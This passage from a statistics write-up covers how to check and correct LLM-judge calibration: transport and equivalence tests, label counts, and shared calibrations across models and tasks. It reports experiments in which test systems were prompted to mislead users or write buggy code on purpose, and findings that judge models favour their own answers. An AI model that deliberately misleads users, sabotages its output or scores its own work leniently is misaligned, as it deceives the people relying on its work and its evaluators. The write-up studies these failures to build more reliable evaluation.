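Grouping the answers by score shows what can make the average residual differ from zero. Let $\mu_{\text{old}}(s)$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}(s)$ be the true average labels at score $s$ for the old and new systems. Then

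$$\mathbb{E}[Y - f(S)] = \sum_s P_{\text{new}}(s)\,\big[\mu_{\text{new}}(s) - \mu_{\text{old}}(s)\big] + \sum_s P_{\text{new}}(s)\,\big[\mu_{\text{old}}(s) - f(s)\big].$$

The first sum is the change in what the scores mean. The second is the error the map already had for the old system, for example because the team fitted it on few labels. A failed test shows that the total is not zero, but not how much each sum contributes. Positive and negative terms can also cancel within each sum.

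### The Arena study

Landesberg and Narayan tried the test in the same Arena experiment they used for level claims. Its 4,961 prompts were opening messages from English conversations, and all five systems answered every one. They fitted the map on the first system's answers and tested it on the other four, so the Bonferroni threshold was 0.0125.

| System | How it differs from the base system | Transport test |
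|---|---|---|
| Base: Llama 3.3 70B, told to be a helpful assistant | – | Source of the map |
| Clone | Different random seed | Passed |
| Modified prompt | Told to imagine parallel universes and pick the response that most improves the user's life | Passed |
| Larger model | Llama 3.1 405B | Passed |
| Unhelpful | Told to confuse and mislead the user | Failed, average residual −0.31, p < 0.001 |

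The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, and the reference labels came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. Both models rated every answer from 0 to 100 for relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–1. A residual of −0.31 means the map overrated the unhelpful system by 31 points on the original scale. According to Landesberg and Narayan, this error was too small to change the system's rank, so they withheld only its absolute score.

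The documentation for *CJE* now describes the experiment as "a model-reference study, not human validation". GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5 followed the same scoring instructions. If both overrate long answers by the same amount, that error cancels out of the residuals, whereas human labels would reveal it.

The one failure was also extreme. With a residual standard deviation of 0.25, fewer than ten labels would usually be enough to detect a bias of 0.31, and a person who read a few of the answers would notice something was wrong. The three systems that passed were similar to the base system. The study therefore shows that the test can tell a similar system from a sabotaged one, but most product updates fall between the two.

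### A model that judged its own code

Landesberg and Narayan found a smaller failure in a second experiment. Five systems wrote solutions to 257 programming problems from the MBPP benchmark, and unit tests provided an objective reference for whether each solution worked. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, estimated the probability that a solution would pass. The researchers fitted the map on solutions by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

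GPT-4o passed the transport test with both an expert prompt and a minimal prompt. GPT-4o-mini, judged by itself, failed with an average residual of −0.065 (p = 0.006). A system that wrote buggy code on purpose failed with an average residual of −0.280. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the GPT-4o-mini result to a model's preference for its own output, and advise against letting any model judge itself without a transport test.

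The advice is sensible, but the judge may just have been poor at telling working code from broken code, whoever wrote it. GPT-4o solved 87.4% of the tasks and GPT-4o-mini solved 80.9%. That 6.5-point difference equals the average residual, so the map gave GPT-4o-mini almost exactly GPT-4o's pass rate. A judge that could hardly tell good code from bad would produce this result without any self-preference, and Landesberg and Narayan report a Youden's J of only 0.05 for code correctness. The map also estimated a pass rate of about 84% for the deliberately buggy system, whose true rate was 56.0%. To isolate self-preference, the researchers would need a second judge of similar skill to score the same solutions.

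The two passes are weak evidence for the same reason. Those systems solved 87.2% and 87.4% of the tasks, so a map that ignored the judge and always returned 0.874 would have passed too. Passing on a system about as good as the old one does not show that the map would detect an improvement or a decline.

### How many labels the test needs

The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a bias of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the smallest detectable bias is

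$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n} = \frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors that the observed average must be from zero for the system to fail. The 0.84 provides enough extra distance for this to happen four times in five. Solving for the number of labels gives

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

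If $\sigma = 0.25$, a plausible value for graded labels, the team can detect a bias of about 0.10 with 50 labels, 0.07 with 100 and 0.05 with 200. Detecting a bias of 0.02 takes (2.8 × 0.25/0.02)² = 1,225 labels. Halving the detectable bias takes four times as many labels.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per system, which is enough to catch errors of five to ten points. The documentation for *CJE* recommends 20 or more for each system in a comparison, but a transport test with 20 labels would detect only biases of about 0.16 or more. If the company wants to know whether a new prompt raised acceptance by two points, neither 20 nor 200 labels would be enough to rule out a bias as large as the improvement.

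Yes-or-no labels usually require a larger sample because their residuals vary more. In the chatbot example, the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.45, so 100 labels are enough to detect a bias of about 0.13, and detecting a bias of 0.05 takes about 635. A team can estimate the standard deviation in advance from the old system's labelled answers, excluding those used to fit the map.

Testing several systems further increases the number of labels needed. The Bonferroni correction for four tests raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.50, so detecting a bias of 0.07 takes about 142 graded labels instead of 100. If the team keeps to 100, the correction makes it more likely to miss a real failure. That is usually the worse mistake here, because it puts a wrong figure in a report, while a false failure leads to some extra labelling.

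### Passing is not proof

A system passes the ordinary test when the data do not rule out a bias of zero, even if they do not rule out a large bias either. With 100 labels and a standard deviation of 0.25, a system whose true bias is 0.05 passes about half the time. With fewer labels it passes more often, so a team can improve its chance of a pass by labelling less.

In an early example from Landesberg and Narayan's documentation, the system passed with 48 labels, an average error of +0.007 and an interval from −0.05 to +0.06. The accompanying text said a pass means "your calibration is still valid", although the interval includes an error of six points. The current version of *CJE* has an "inconclusive" verdict as well as "pass" and "fail", and two other statuses for tests that it did not grade or did not run.

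An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a tolerance, the largest error that would not change its decision. It then assumes that the bias is larger than this, and accepts the map only if the data rule that out. In practice, it computes a 90% interval for the average residual and checks that the whole interval lies within the tolerance. The 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests, one for each direction, at the 5% level. The condition is

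$$|\bar r| + 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} < \text{tolerance}.$$

With 100 labels and a standard deviation of 0.25, the second term is 1.645 × 0.025 = 0.041. If the tolerance is 0.05, the observed average must be within about 0.009 of zero to pass the equivalence test, whereas the ordinary test accepts any average within 0.049 of zero. An observed average of 0.03 would pass the ordinary test but fail the equivalence test, because the true bias could easily be 0.06.

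The table compares the two tests for a standard deviation of 0.25 and a tolerance of 0.05.

| Labels | Ordinary test: passes if the average is within | Bias it detects with 80% power | Equivalence test: passes if the average is within | Chance that an unbiased map passes the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.069 | 0.10 | Cannot pass | 0% |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.07 | 0.009 | 28% |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 76% |
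| 1,225 | 0.014 | 0.02 | 0.038 | Almost 100% |

With 100 labels, even an unbiased map fails the equivalence test 72% of the time. The team needs about 215 labels for an 80% chance of confirming an unbiased map, and more if the map has a small, tolerable bias. Failing the equivalence test does not show that the map is wrong. If the map passes the ordinary test but fails this one, the team doesn't yet know enough and should label more answers or report a wider margin.

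The equivalence test also gives the team a reason to collect more labels, since a small sample can no longer produce a pass. It is the better default for a level claim that matters, though the ordinary test is still useful for catching large failures early. Both tests need labels from the new setting. Afrin and Shihab tried a certificate for rejecting a map with only 4, 8 or 16 labels when the task itself changes.

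### Errors that cancel

Either test can pass a map whose errors cancel in the average, like the earlier one that gave code and creative writing the same 0.8. Suppose the team labels 50 low-scoring answers and 50 high-scoring ones, and the average residual is +0.07 in the low group and −0.07 in the high group. The residuals average to zero over all 100 answers, so the overall level is right even though the map is wrong in both groups.

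Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the average residual within ranges of scores, such as tenths of the distribution. To test all the ranges at once, a team can divide each range's average residual by its standard error, square the results and add them up. In the example, each standard error is 0.035 and the sum is 7.8. If both true averages were zero, a sum this large would occur only about 2% of the time, so the combined test rejects a map that passed the check of the overall average.

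If the team splits 200 labels into ten score ranges, each range has only 20 labels, and the team can detect only a bias of about 0.16 or more in each, or about 0.20 after the Bonferroni correction for ten tests. Two or three ranges, with a boundary at the score at which the team releases an answer, are usually more useful. The team can also label extra answers near that boundary and give them less weight when it computes the overall level.

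The same applies to kinds of question, languages and groups of customers. If 5% of the questions are in Spanish, a random sample of 100 answers will contain about five of them, and the team will learn almost nothing about Spanish from the overall result. The team has to choose these groups in advance and sample enough answers from each. If it searches through dozens of groups afterwards, some will appear to fail by chance.

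A team can check, without new labels, how many new scores fall outside the range of scores in the labelled set. Isotonic regression gives all scores below the lowest labelled score the same value, whatever their true acceptance rate. Landesberg and Narayan flag a system when more than 5% of its scores fall outside the labelled range and the map is flat at the edges. If labels lie between 0 and 1, the out-of-range scores can bias the level by at most their share of all scores. This count doesn't include scores that are inside the range but in a part of it with few labels. For the system that wrote buggy code on purpose, 31% of the scores fell below the tenth percentile of the base system's scores.

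Ameur and colleagues apply similar reasoning to entire categories of cases that have no labels. In one of their examples, the unlabelled categories made up 20% of the total, and the other 80% contributed 0.445 to the success rate. Without further assumptions, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.445 to 0.645. Extrapolating from short task attempts gave 0.431, which is below that range. The true rate was 0.525.

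### Uncertainty in the map itself

The ordinary t-test treats the map as fixed. This is correct if the team only wants to know whether the map gives the right level for the new chatbot, because the map's original errors count as much as any new ones. If the team also wants to know whether the new chatbot changed what a score means, it has to allow for the chance that the map was wrong from the start.

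Suppose the average residual is −0.055 on 100 new labels, with a standard error of 0.025. The p-value is 0.03, so the map fails. If the team fitted the map on 200 labels, the map's average might have a standard error of about 0.018. The combined standard error is $\sqrt{0.025^2 + 0.018^2} = 0.031$, and the p-value rises to about 0.07. The team still has reason to distrust the level, but less reason to attribute the error to the new chatbot. Landesberg and Narayan estimate the uncertainty from fitting the map by leaving out one part of the calibration labels at a time, refitting the map and recording how much the result changes.

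This uncertainty also affects the levels the team reports after a pass. With 1,000 Arena prompts and labels on 5% of them, fitting the map contributed about 90% of the variance in the estimated level. Landesberg and Narayan compared several ways to compute 95% intervals across eight combinations of sample size and label share. Intervals that treated the map as fixed contained the true level only 15 to 52% of the time. When the researchers refitted the map on 2,000 resampled data sets and added an average-residual correction, the intervals contained the true level 93 to 99% of the time.

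Even an interval that accounts for uncertainty in fitting the map does not include the risk that the map is wrong for a new model or prompt. The *CJE* documentation gives an example, using invented data, that compares a production system with ten human labels to a candidate with none. The production system's interval runs from 0.696 to 0.876. The candidate's interval is narrower, from 0.766 to 0.882, because its calculation assumes that the map is right for the candidate. *CJE* therefore marks the candidate's result "borrowed calibration".

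The test needs labels that were not used to fit the map. If a team refits an isotonic map on its 100 new labels and computes residuals on the same 100 answers, the average residual will be zero even if the map predicts other answers badly.

### Correcting the level without refitting

After a failed test, the team already has an estimate of the error and can add it to the level. This is an *intercept correction*:

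$$\hat\theta_{\text{corrected}} = \text{average prediction on all answers} + \text{average residual on the labelled ones}.$$

In the chatbot example, this gives 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58, with a margin of about ±0.09 from the 100 labels. The formula is prediction-powered inference with fresh labels and $\lambda = 1$, applied to the map's predictions instead of the judge's raw verdicts. If the labelled answers are a random sample, the corrected level is unbiased even if the map is wrong.

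Landesberg and Narayan nevertheless recommend withholding level claims after a failure, or refitting the map if possible, because the correction fixes only the average. For the new chatbot's answers with a score of 0.8, subtracting 0.15 from the map's 0.70 gives 0.55. This matches the average acceptance rate for those answers, but the rate is 75% for short answers and 50% for long ones. The same subtraction would turn a prediction of 0.10 into −0.05, which is not a possible acceptance rate. The correction also applies to only one version of the chatbot, so the next version requires new labels.

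Their recommendation is stricter than necessary for a claim about a single average. The corrected 0.58 is a valid estimate, and its wide margin reflects how little the team knows. Decisions about individual answers do need a refitted map, and how to refit it depends on how many labels the team has and what changed.

A team should decide whether to apply the correction before it sees the test result. If it corrects only after a failed test, then with 100 labels and a standard deviation of 0.25, it will leave a true bias of 0.05 uncorrected about half the time. It would then publish a level five points off, perhaps with a margin of only one or two points. Always correcting avoids this but widens the margin to at least ±0.05. Ameur and colleagues correct every estimate by adding weighted residuals from a random audit, and they recommend this as the default for any team that can pay for human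 labels.

### What tests without labels can show

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to test a judge without them. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, damage a model's input by increasing amounts and check whether its performance falls. If it doesn't, the model may not be using the information in the input. They fit a line to the accuracy $A_{k,r}$ in repetition $r$ at noise level $n_k$,

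$$A_{k,r} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n_k + \varepsilon_{k,r},$$

and accept the model for the task only if the slope $\beta_1$ is significantly below zero.

Researchers tested GPT-5-mini with 20 worked examples in each prompt and five repetitions per noise level. They dropped words and added typing errors in four text datasets, such as film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, and accuracy fell significantly on all four. When they added random noise to the values in tables of numbers, accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification datasets, and a similar measure fell on 5 of 21 datasets where the model had to predict a number.

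Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that where noise made no difference, the model relied on shortcuts or memorised facts. But a model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, so noise may have made no difference only because the task was too hard. In a follow-up on clean data, median accuracy was 0.62 on datasets where noise made no difference and 0.69 on the others. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.04 to +0.19, so the data are also consistent with no difference.

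The method still needs labels to measure accuracy, but it needs fewer because the researchers can reuse the same labelled items at every noise level. The experiments tested GPT-5-mini on classifying reviews and tables, not on scoring another AI system's output.

A chatbot team could run a version that needs no labels. It could delete key steps from good answers, or swap in the wrong refund deadline, and check that the judge's scores fall. A judge that gives the damaged answers the same scores is unfit for the task, and the team can discard it before paying any reviewers. But the team doesn't know how much less people would like the damaged answers. If the scores fall from 0.9 to 0.8, the judge passes whether human acceptance falls to 80% or to 30%.

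A noise test also cannot detect the error that broke the chatbot team's map. A judge that overrates every long answer by 0.15 can still lower its score when someone adds mistakes to one, so it can pass the test even though its average residual on long answers is still −0.15.

Another approach compares several judges. Ameur and colleagues show that three judges' patterns of agreement determine the true success rate if each judge does better than chance and their mistakes are independent among cases of the same type with the same true outcome. In practice, judges often make the same mistakes, especially if they share an underlying model. As the researchers increased this dependence in a simulation, the estimate's average error rose from 0.009 to 0.034 without human labels, but stayed between 0.006 and 0.010 when people labelled a random 10% of the cases. A team cannot tell from the judges'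 verdicts alone how dependent their mistakes are, so it needs some human labels even to know whether it can trust the panel.

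## Comparing several models with one shared calibration

Suppose a company is choosing among ten models for its chatbot. Labelling 200 answers from each model takes 2,000 human labels. The company could instead label 200 answers from one model, estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from them, and use those two numbers to correct the judged pass rates of all ten. This takes a tenth as many labels, and the company can later evaluate an eleventh model without new ones. But it works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's answers.

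### The case for sharing

Besides the saving, there is a statistical reason to share one calibration. Lee and colleagues argue, for the Rogan–Gladen correction, that a judge's sensitivity and specificity do not change merely because one model gives more good answers than another.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, use the same property to choose between judges. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 answers broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless answers, so its Youden's J was 0.61. A second judge caught 57% and cleared 92%, for a J of 0.49. The second had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because most of the answers were harmless. But the first is better for comparing models. If a judge's error rates are the same on models A and B, it shrinks the true difference between them by a factor of $J$:

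$$p_B - p_A = J\,(\theta_B - \theta_A).$$

Two models whose violation rates differ by 10 points would appear about 6 points apart with the first judge and 5 with the second.

Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes stable error rates across models, and that a judge that favours its own model family would distort the estimates whatever metric the team used to choose it. They recommend including several models' answers in the labelled set.

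### How a lead becomes a deficit

Suppose the company labels answers from model A and correctly finds that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.5. On model B's answers, both rates are 0.65, but the company hasn't measured them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.65 and 0.65 |
| Judged pass rate | 0.575 | 0.53 |
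| Corrected with A's error rates | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Model B is actually 5 points better, but it trails by 4.5 points in the raw scores, and the correction doubles that deficit to 9 points.

B's judged pass rate is 7 points lower than A's error rates would imply. The judge passes 15 points fewer of B's good answers, which make up 60% of the total, and this lowers the rate by 9 points. It also passes 5 points more of B's bad answers, which make up the other 40%, and this raises the rate by 2 points. Dividing the 7-point shortfall by a J of 0.5 doubles it to 14 points.

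Fiedler derives the general formula. If $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are B's sensitivity and specificity minus A's, the bias in B's corrected pass rate is

$$\text{bias}_B = \frac{\theta_B\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta_B)\,\Delta q_0}{J_A}.$$

With a weaker judge whose J on model A was 0.2, the same 7-point discrepancy would become a 35-point error. Dividing by J is necessary because the judge shrinks true differences, but any method that restores them also enlarges the effect of anything else that changed the judged rate.

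Fiedler also shows that the corrected difference between two models simplifies to the raw difference divided by J:

$$\hat\theta_B - \hat\theta_A = \frac{\hat p_B - \hat p_A}{\hat J}.$$

As long as J is positive, a shared calibration therefore never changes which model scores higher. It can improve the estimate of the gap between two models, but if the raw scores rank them in the wrong order, the corrected scores will too.

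The confidence interval doesn't reveal the error either. With 2,000 judged answers from each model and 200 labels from A, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −0.16 to −0.02, which excludes both zero and the true lead of +0.05. Judging more answers, or labelling more of A's, would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### Do judges make the same errors on every model?

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the weak and strong models' errors came from the same problems. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern. Weak models often contradicted themselves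 in their solutions, while strong models tended to build a consistent argument on an early mistake. Sensitivity, the share of correct solutions a judge accepts, varied much less and rose slightly with the strength of the model being judged.

A calibration from a weak model can therefore overestimate how many problems a strong one solves. Suppose a judge with those two specificities accepts 90% of both models' correct solutions, and the stronger model solves 80% of the problems. Using the weaker model's calibration, we would estimate that the stronger model solves 98%.

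Sensitivity can also depend on which model wrote the answer. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking mathematical solutions step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85% of those in GPT-5's.

Some of these differences reflect a judge's preference for its own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often judges passed answers that had failed an objective criterion, such as a unit test. On a coding benchmark, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right, but it wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. A team that checked only overall accuracy would miss this bias. On HealthBench, whose criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. But two Llama judges were harder on their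 own answers than on other models', so a team can't assume the direction of the bias.

More recent judges also treat models differently. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five judges 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers from nine systems. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own provider's systems more than human voters did. GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's systems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them more harshly than the voters did. The two judges closest to the voters ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as the voters did, while GPT-6 Luna matched them on only 21. Because the votes record preferences, a judge that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong about quality, but it is a poor substitute for the voters.

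A judge's error rates can differ between models even if it has no preference for any of them. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes the same problem in medicine. Tests make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, so sensitivity and specificity depend on how many such cases a population contains. A pregnancy test will look more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where more women are in the first days of pregnancy. In a simulation in which 20% of people had a disease, sensitivity was 85% with many borderline cases and 98% with few.

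This weakens the statistical argument for sharing, because a model that gives more good answers may also give a different share of borderline ones. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests, about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with how common the disease was.

### Fiedler's simulations

Fiedler simulated a comparison in which model B was truly 5 points better than model A and measured how often each method's 95% interval contained that difference. The simulated judge was equally accurate on good and bad answers from any one model, but its J could differ between the two models.

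In the first set of simulations, J was 0.05 higher on B than on A, and Fiedler varied the judge's overall quality. The shared Rogan–Gladen intervals contained the true difference less than 95% of the time even with a moderately good judge, and the bias grew as J fell. By the formula above, if B's true pass rate is 0.7 and the labels come from A, the bias is about 0.01 when A's J is 0.8. When A's J is 0.2, the bias is 0.05, as large as B's real lead.

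In the second set, J on model A stayed at 0.3 while J on model B rose. Once the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with labels from each model kept coverage close to 95% in both sets. Rogan–Gladen with separate labels also avoided most of the bias, but its estimates varied much more.

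These conditions favored the shared correction. When sensitivity and specificity rise together, the judge passes more good answers and fewer bad ones, so the two effects partly cancel. At a true pass rate of 0.5, they cancel completely.

### The MMLU-Pro case study

Fiedler then compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from the answer key. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. He treated Qwen as an existing model with labels and Gemma 3 as a new model without any, so the shared correction used each judge's error rates on Qwen for both models.

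The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in each subject. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, half from each model. The separate Rogan–Gladen correction used twice as many.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 / Qwen | True lead | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 / 0.38 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 | +0.149 |
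| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 / 0.53 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | −0.066 | +0.137 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 / 0.67 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.14 / 0.18 | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | −0.130 | +0.011 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | 0.39 / 0.49 | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 | −0.056 | +0.010 |
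| Engineering, Mistral Large | 0.34 / 0.45 | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | −0.073 | +0.044 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 0.37 / 0.43 | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 | +0.023 | +0.055 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other. The 95% intervals for the difference were −49 to −19 points and −34 to −12 points, so a team would have confidently rejected the better model. Mistral Large, one of the judges, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's.

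Gemma 4 also accepted 75% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, which suggests that the cause was in the answers rather than in one judge's preferences. Gemma 3 may sometimes have chosen the right option after reasoning that did not support it. If so, the judges followed the prompt, but their verdicts were still a poor guide to accuracy. Family preference is unlikely to explain this, because Gemma 4 is related to Gemma 3.

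Fiedler proposes $\Delta J$, the difference in J between the two models, as a warning sign. It worked in biology, where the values were −0.29 and −0.35 and both intervals were well below zero. In mathematics it gave no clear warning, since the values were −0.12 and −0.03, both intervals included zero, and J was moderate or better for both models. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 significantly behind when the models were practically tied. With Gemma 4 as the judge, sensitivity differed by only 4 points between the two models and specificity by 1, and neither difference was statistically significant. Those gaps are enough to explain a 5-point error in Gemma 3's corrected score.

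The engineering result with Mistral Large shows a weakness in $\Delta J$. The judge was more lenient towards Gemma 3, passing more of that model's good answers and many more of its bad ones. These changes have opposite effects on J, so $\Delta J$ was only −0.10 and its interval included zero. But both raise the judged pass rate. Specificity was 0.64 for Gemma 3 compared with 0.80, a clearly significant difference, and the shared correction gave Gemma 3 a pass rate of 0.61 when the true rate was 0.39.

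Raw comparisons were sometimes right by luck. In law, Mistral Large overrated both models by 39 points, so the raw difference between them was almost exactly right.

### Labels from each model

PPI++ with separate labels gets more reliable results from the same number of labels because it relies less on a weak judge. Fiedler gives the approximate best weight on the judge's verdicts as

$$\lambda \approx \frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J}{p(1-p)}.$$

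As J approaches zero, so does the weight λ, and the estimate approaches the average human label. At worst, the method is therefore as precise as a small human evaluation. For Gemma 3's biology answers with Mistral Large as the judge, λ is about 0.08. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so its errors grow without limit as J approaches zero. In biology, the separate Rogan–Gladen interval with the same judge ran from −0.64 to +0.53.

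A team cannot keep this advantage while sharing the labels. Suppose it has labels only for model A and estimates B's pass rate as

$$\hat\theta_B = \bar Y_A + \lambda\,(\hat p_B - \hat p_A).$$

If the error rates are constant, the judged difference is J times the true difference, so the estimate is unbiased only if λ = 1/J. Fiedler shows that the formula becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction at that value. In the earlier example, it gives 0.55 + 2 × (0.53 − 0.575) = 0.46, the same wrong answer as before.

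Calibrating each model with its own labels takes many labels. If the company splits its 200 labels evenly between A and B and judges 2,000 other answers from each, PPI++ estimates B's lead without bias, but the margin of error is about ±0.13, usually too wide to show which model is better. Narrowing it to ±0.05 takes about 1,300 labels in total. A better formula would not help much, since Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ with the best λ already has the smallest large-sample variance possible for pass-or-fail verdicts without further assumptions.

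PPI++ also failed in biology. It identified the better model, but it put the lead at about 14 points instead of 5, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. Doubling the labels narrowed the intervals but didn't move them much closer to the true values. All the estimates came from one random split of the questions. Because the judge had so little weight, a chance difference between the calibration and test questions would pass almost directly into the estimates, which may explain much of the error.

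### When sharing is defensible

A team that wants to share a calibration should first label some answers from each model and compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately. Comparing only J would miss a difference in how lenient the judge is toward each model. If the judge's true sensitivity and specificity for model B in the worked example were 0.9 and 0.6, J would still be 0.5, but the shared correction would give a pass rate of 0.80 instead of the true 0.60.

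This check uses up much of the saving. In the original example, J falls from 0.5 on A to 0.3 on B. Detecting that drop four times in five takes about 320 labels from each model, half of them for good answers. Fiedler accepts that the check reduces the saving, but argues that once teams have established stability for a particular judge and set of models, they can share the calibration in later evaluations of those models. Evidence from Zhou and colleagues suggests caution about extending the shared calibration to a stronger model.

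If the team mainly needs to know whether B's corrected pass rate is right, a transport test takes less labeling. The team can label a random sample of B's answers and compare the human acceptance rate with the corrected rate of 0.46. About 100 labels would be enough to detect the 14-point error four times in five, but detecting a 5-point error, the size of B's true lead, would take about 750.

A team can also work out how large a lead must be to outweigh a plausible mismatch in error rates. If neither error rate differs between the two models by more than $d$, the bias formula implies that the mismatch can shift the judged pass rate by at most $d$. So if the labelled outputs came from one of the two models, a raw lead larger than $d$ indicates which model is better, apart from sampling error. If they came from a third model, and each of the two may differ from it by $d$, the lead must exceed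 $2d$. In the worked example, $d$ is 0.15 and the raw difference is only 0.045. The raw difference was also smaller than the larger of the two gaps in error rates in all eight of Fiedler's comparisons.

The company with ten candidates could therefore drop the models that trail by a wide margin on the judge's scores, and use its labels on the few that remain. The first step doesn't need a shared calibration, because the raw scores put the models in the same order as the calibrated ones.

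## Moving a calibration map to a different kind of task

The last two sections covered moving a map between models that answered the same kind of question. Teams also want to move a map between tasks. Suppose a company runs a mathematics tutor and has paid people to label several hundred of its answers. The company then adds one feature that summarises lessons and another that writes code. It has no labels for either, but the judge still returns scores from 0 to 1, so the team could apply the mathematics map to them.

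The tutor may solve 80% of the mathematics problems but only 50% of the coding ones. Judging also differs between tasks, because the judge can compare a mathematics answer with one correct number, while a good summary can take many forms. A score of 0.8 may therefore correspond to a different probability of passing for a summary than for a mathematics answer, even after the team adjusts for the change in pass rate.

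### Eight tasks and 1,176 transfers

Afrin and Shihab measured how often moving a calibration map to a different kind of task goes wrong. They used eight tasks: mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, finding an answer in a passage, two kinds of yes-or-no question, questions that invite common misconceptions, summaries, and code. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 40 questions from each. Judges read each answer beside a reference answer and gave a probability that the model's answer was correct.

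A *transfer* applies one judge's map from a source task to a target task. Eight tasks form 56 ordered pairs, so the eight main judges (1 to 7 billion parameters) gave 448 transfers. Four larger judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. The eight main judges also scored a second small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the same questions, which added 448 transfers and brought the total to 1,176.

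The researchers split each task's 40 labels into groups of 24 and 16. On the source task, they fitted the map to the 24 labels and used the 16 to estimate the share of correct answers. On the target task, they used the 16 to stand in for a small sample that a team might collect, and tested the result on the 24. They therefore never used the same label both to make a prediction and to check it.

The main measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better: at a predicted probability of 0.8, a correct answer scores 0.04 and an incorrect one scores 0.64. A map was counted as harmful if its Brier score on the target task was higher than that of the raw judge scores. The table gives the results for the eight main judges, with results on the second model's answers after the slash.

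| Map | Labels used to fit it | Change in Brier score | Transfers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from the source task | −0.052 / −0.058 | 34% / 24% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from the source task | −0.078 / −0.113 | 33% / 22% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the source task | −0.147 / −0.143 | 13% / 8% |
| Pooled temperature scaling | 168 from the seven other tasks | −0.163 / −0.152 | 17% / 9% |
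| Platt scaling | 16 from the target task | −0.136 / −0.102 | 12% / 11% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target task | −0.171 / −0.155 | 9% / 5% |

Source-fitted Platt scaling did harm more often than temperature scaling, probably because its offset carries the old task's pass rate to the new one. Suppose a model gets 10% of its mathematics answers right, and the judge's scores barely distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The fitted map then gives almost every answer a probability of about 0.1. If the same map is applied to the model's summaries, 60% of which are good, its Brier score is about 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.49. About a fifth of the source-fitted Platt maps were almost flat in this way. Temperature scaling has no offset, so it can move a score towards 0.5 but not past it.

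That pull may account for most of the improvement. The raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, while a judge that gave every answer 0.5 would get 0.25. Temperature scaling with 16 target labels reached 0.243, and every other map in the table scored above 0.25 on the first model's answers. The judges' scores held little information for a map to recover, since their average AUROC was 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing.

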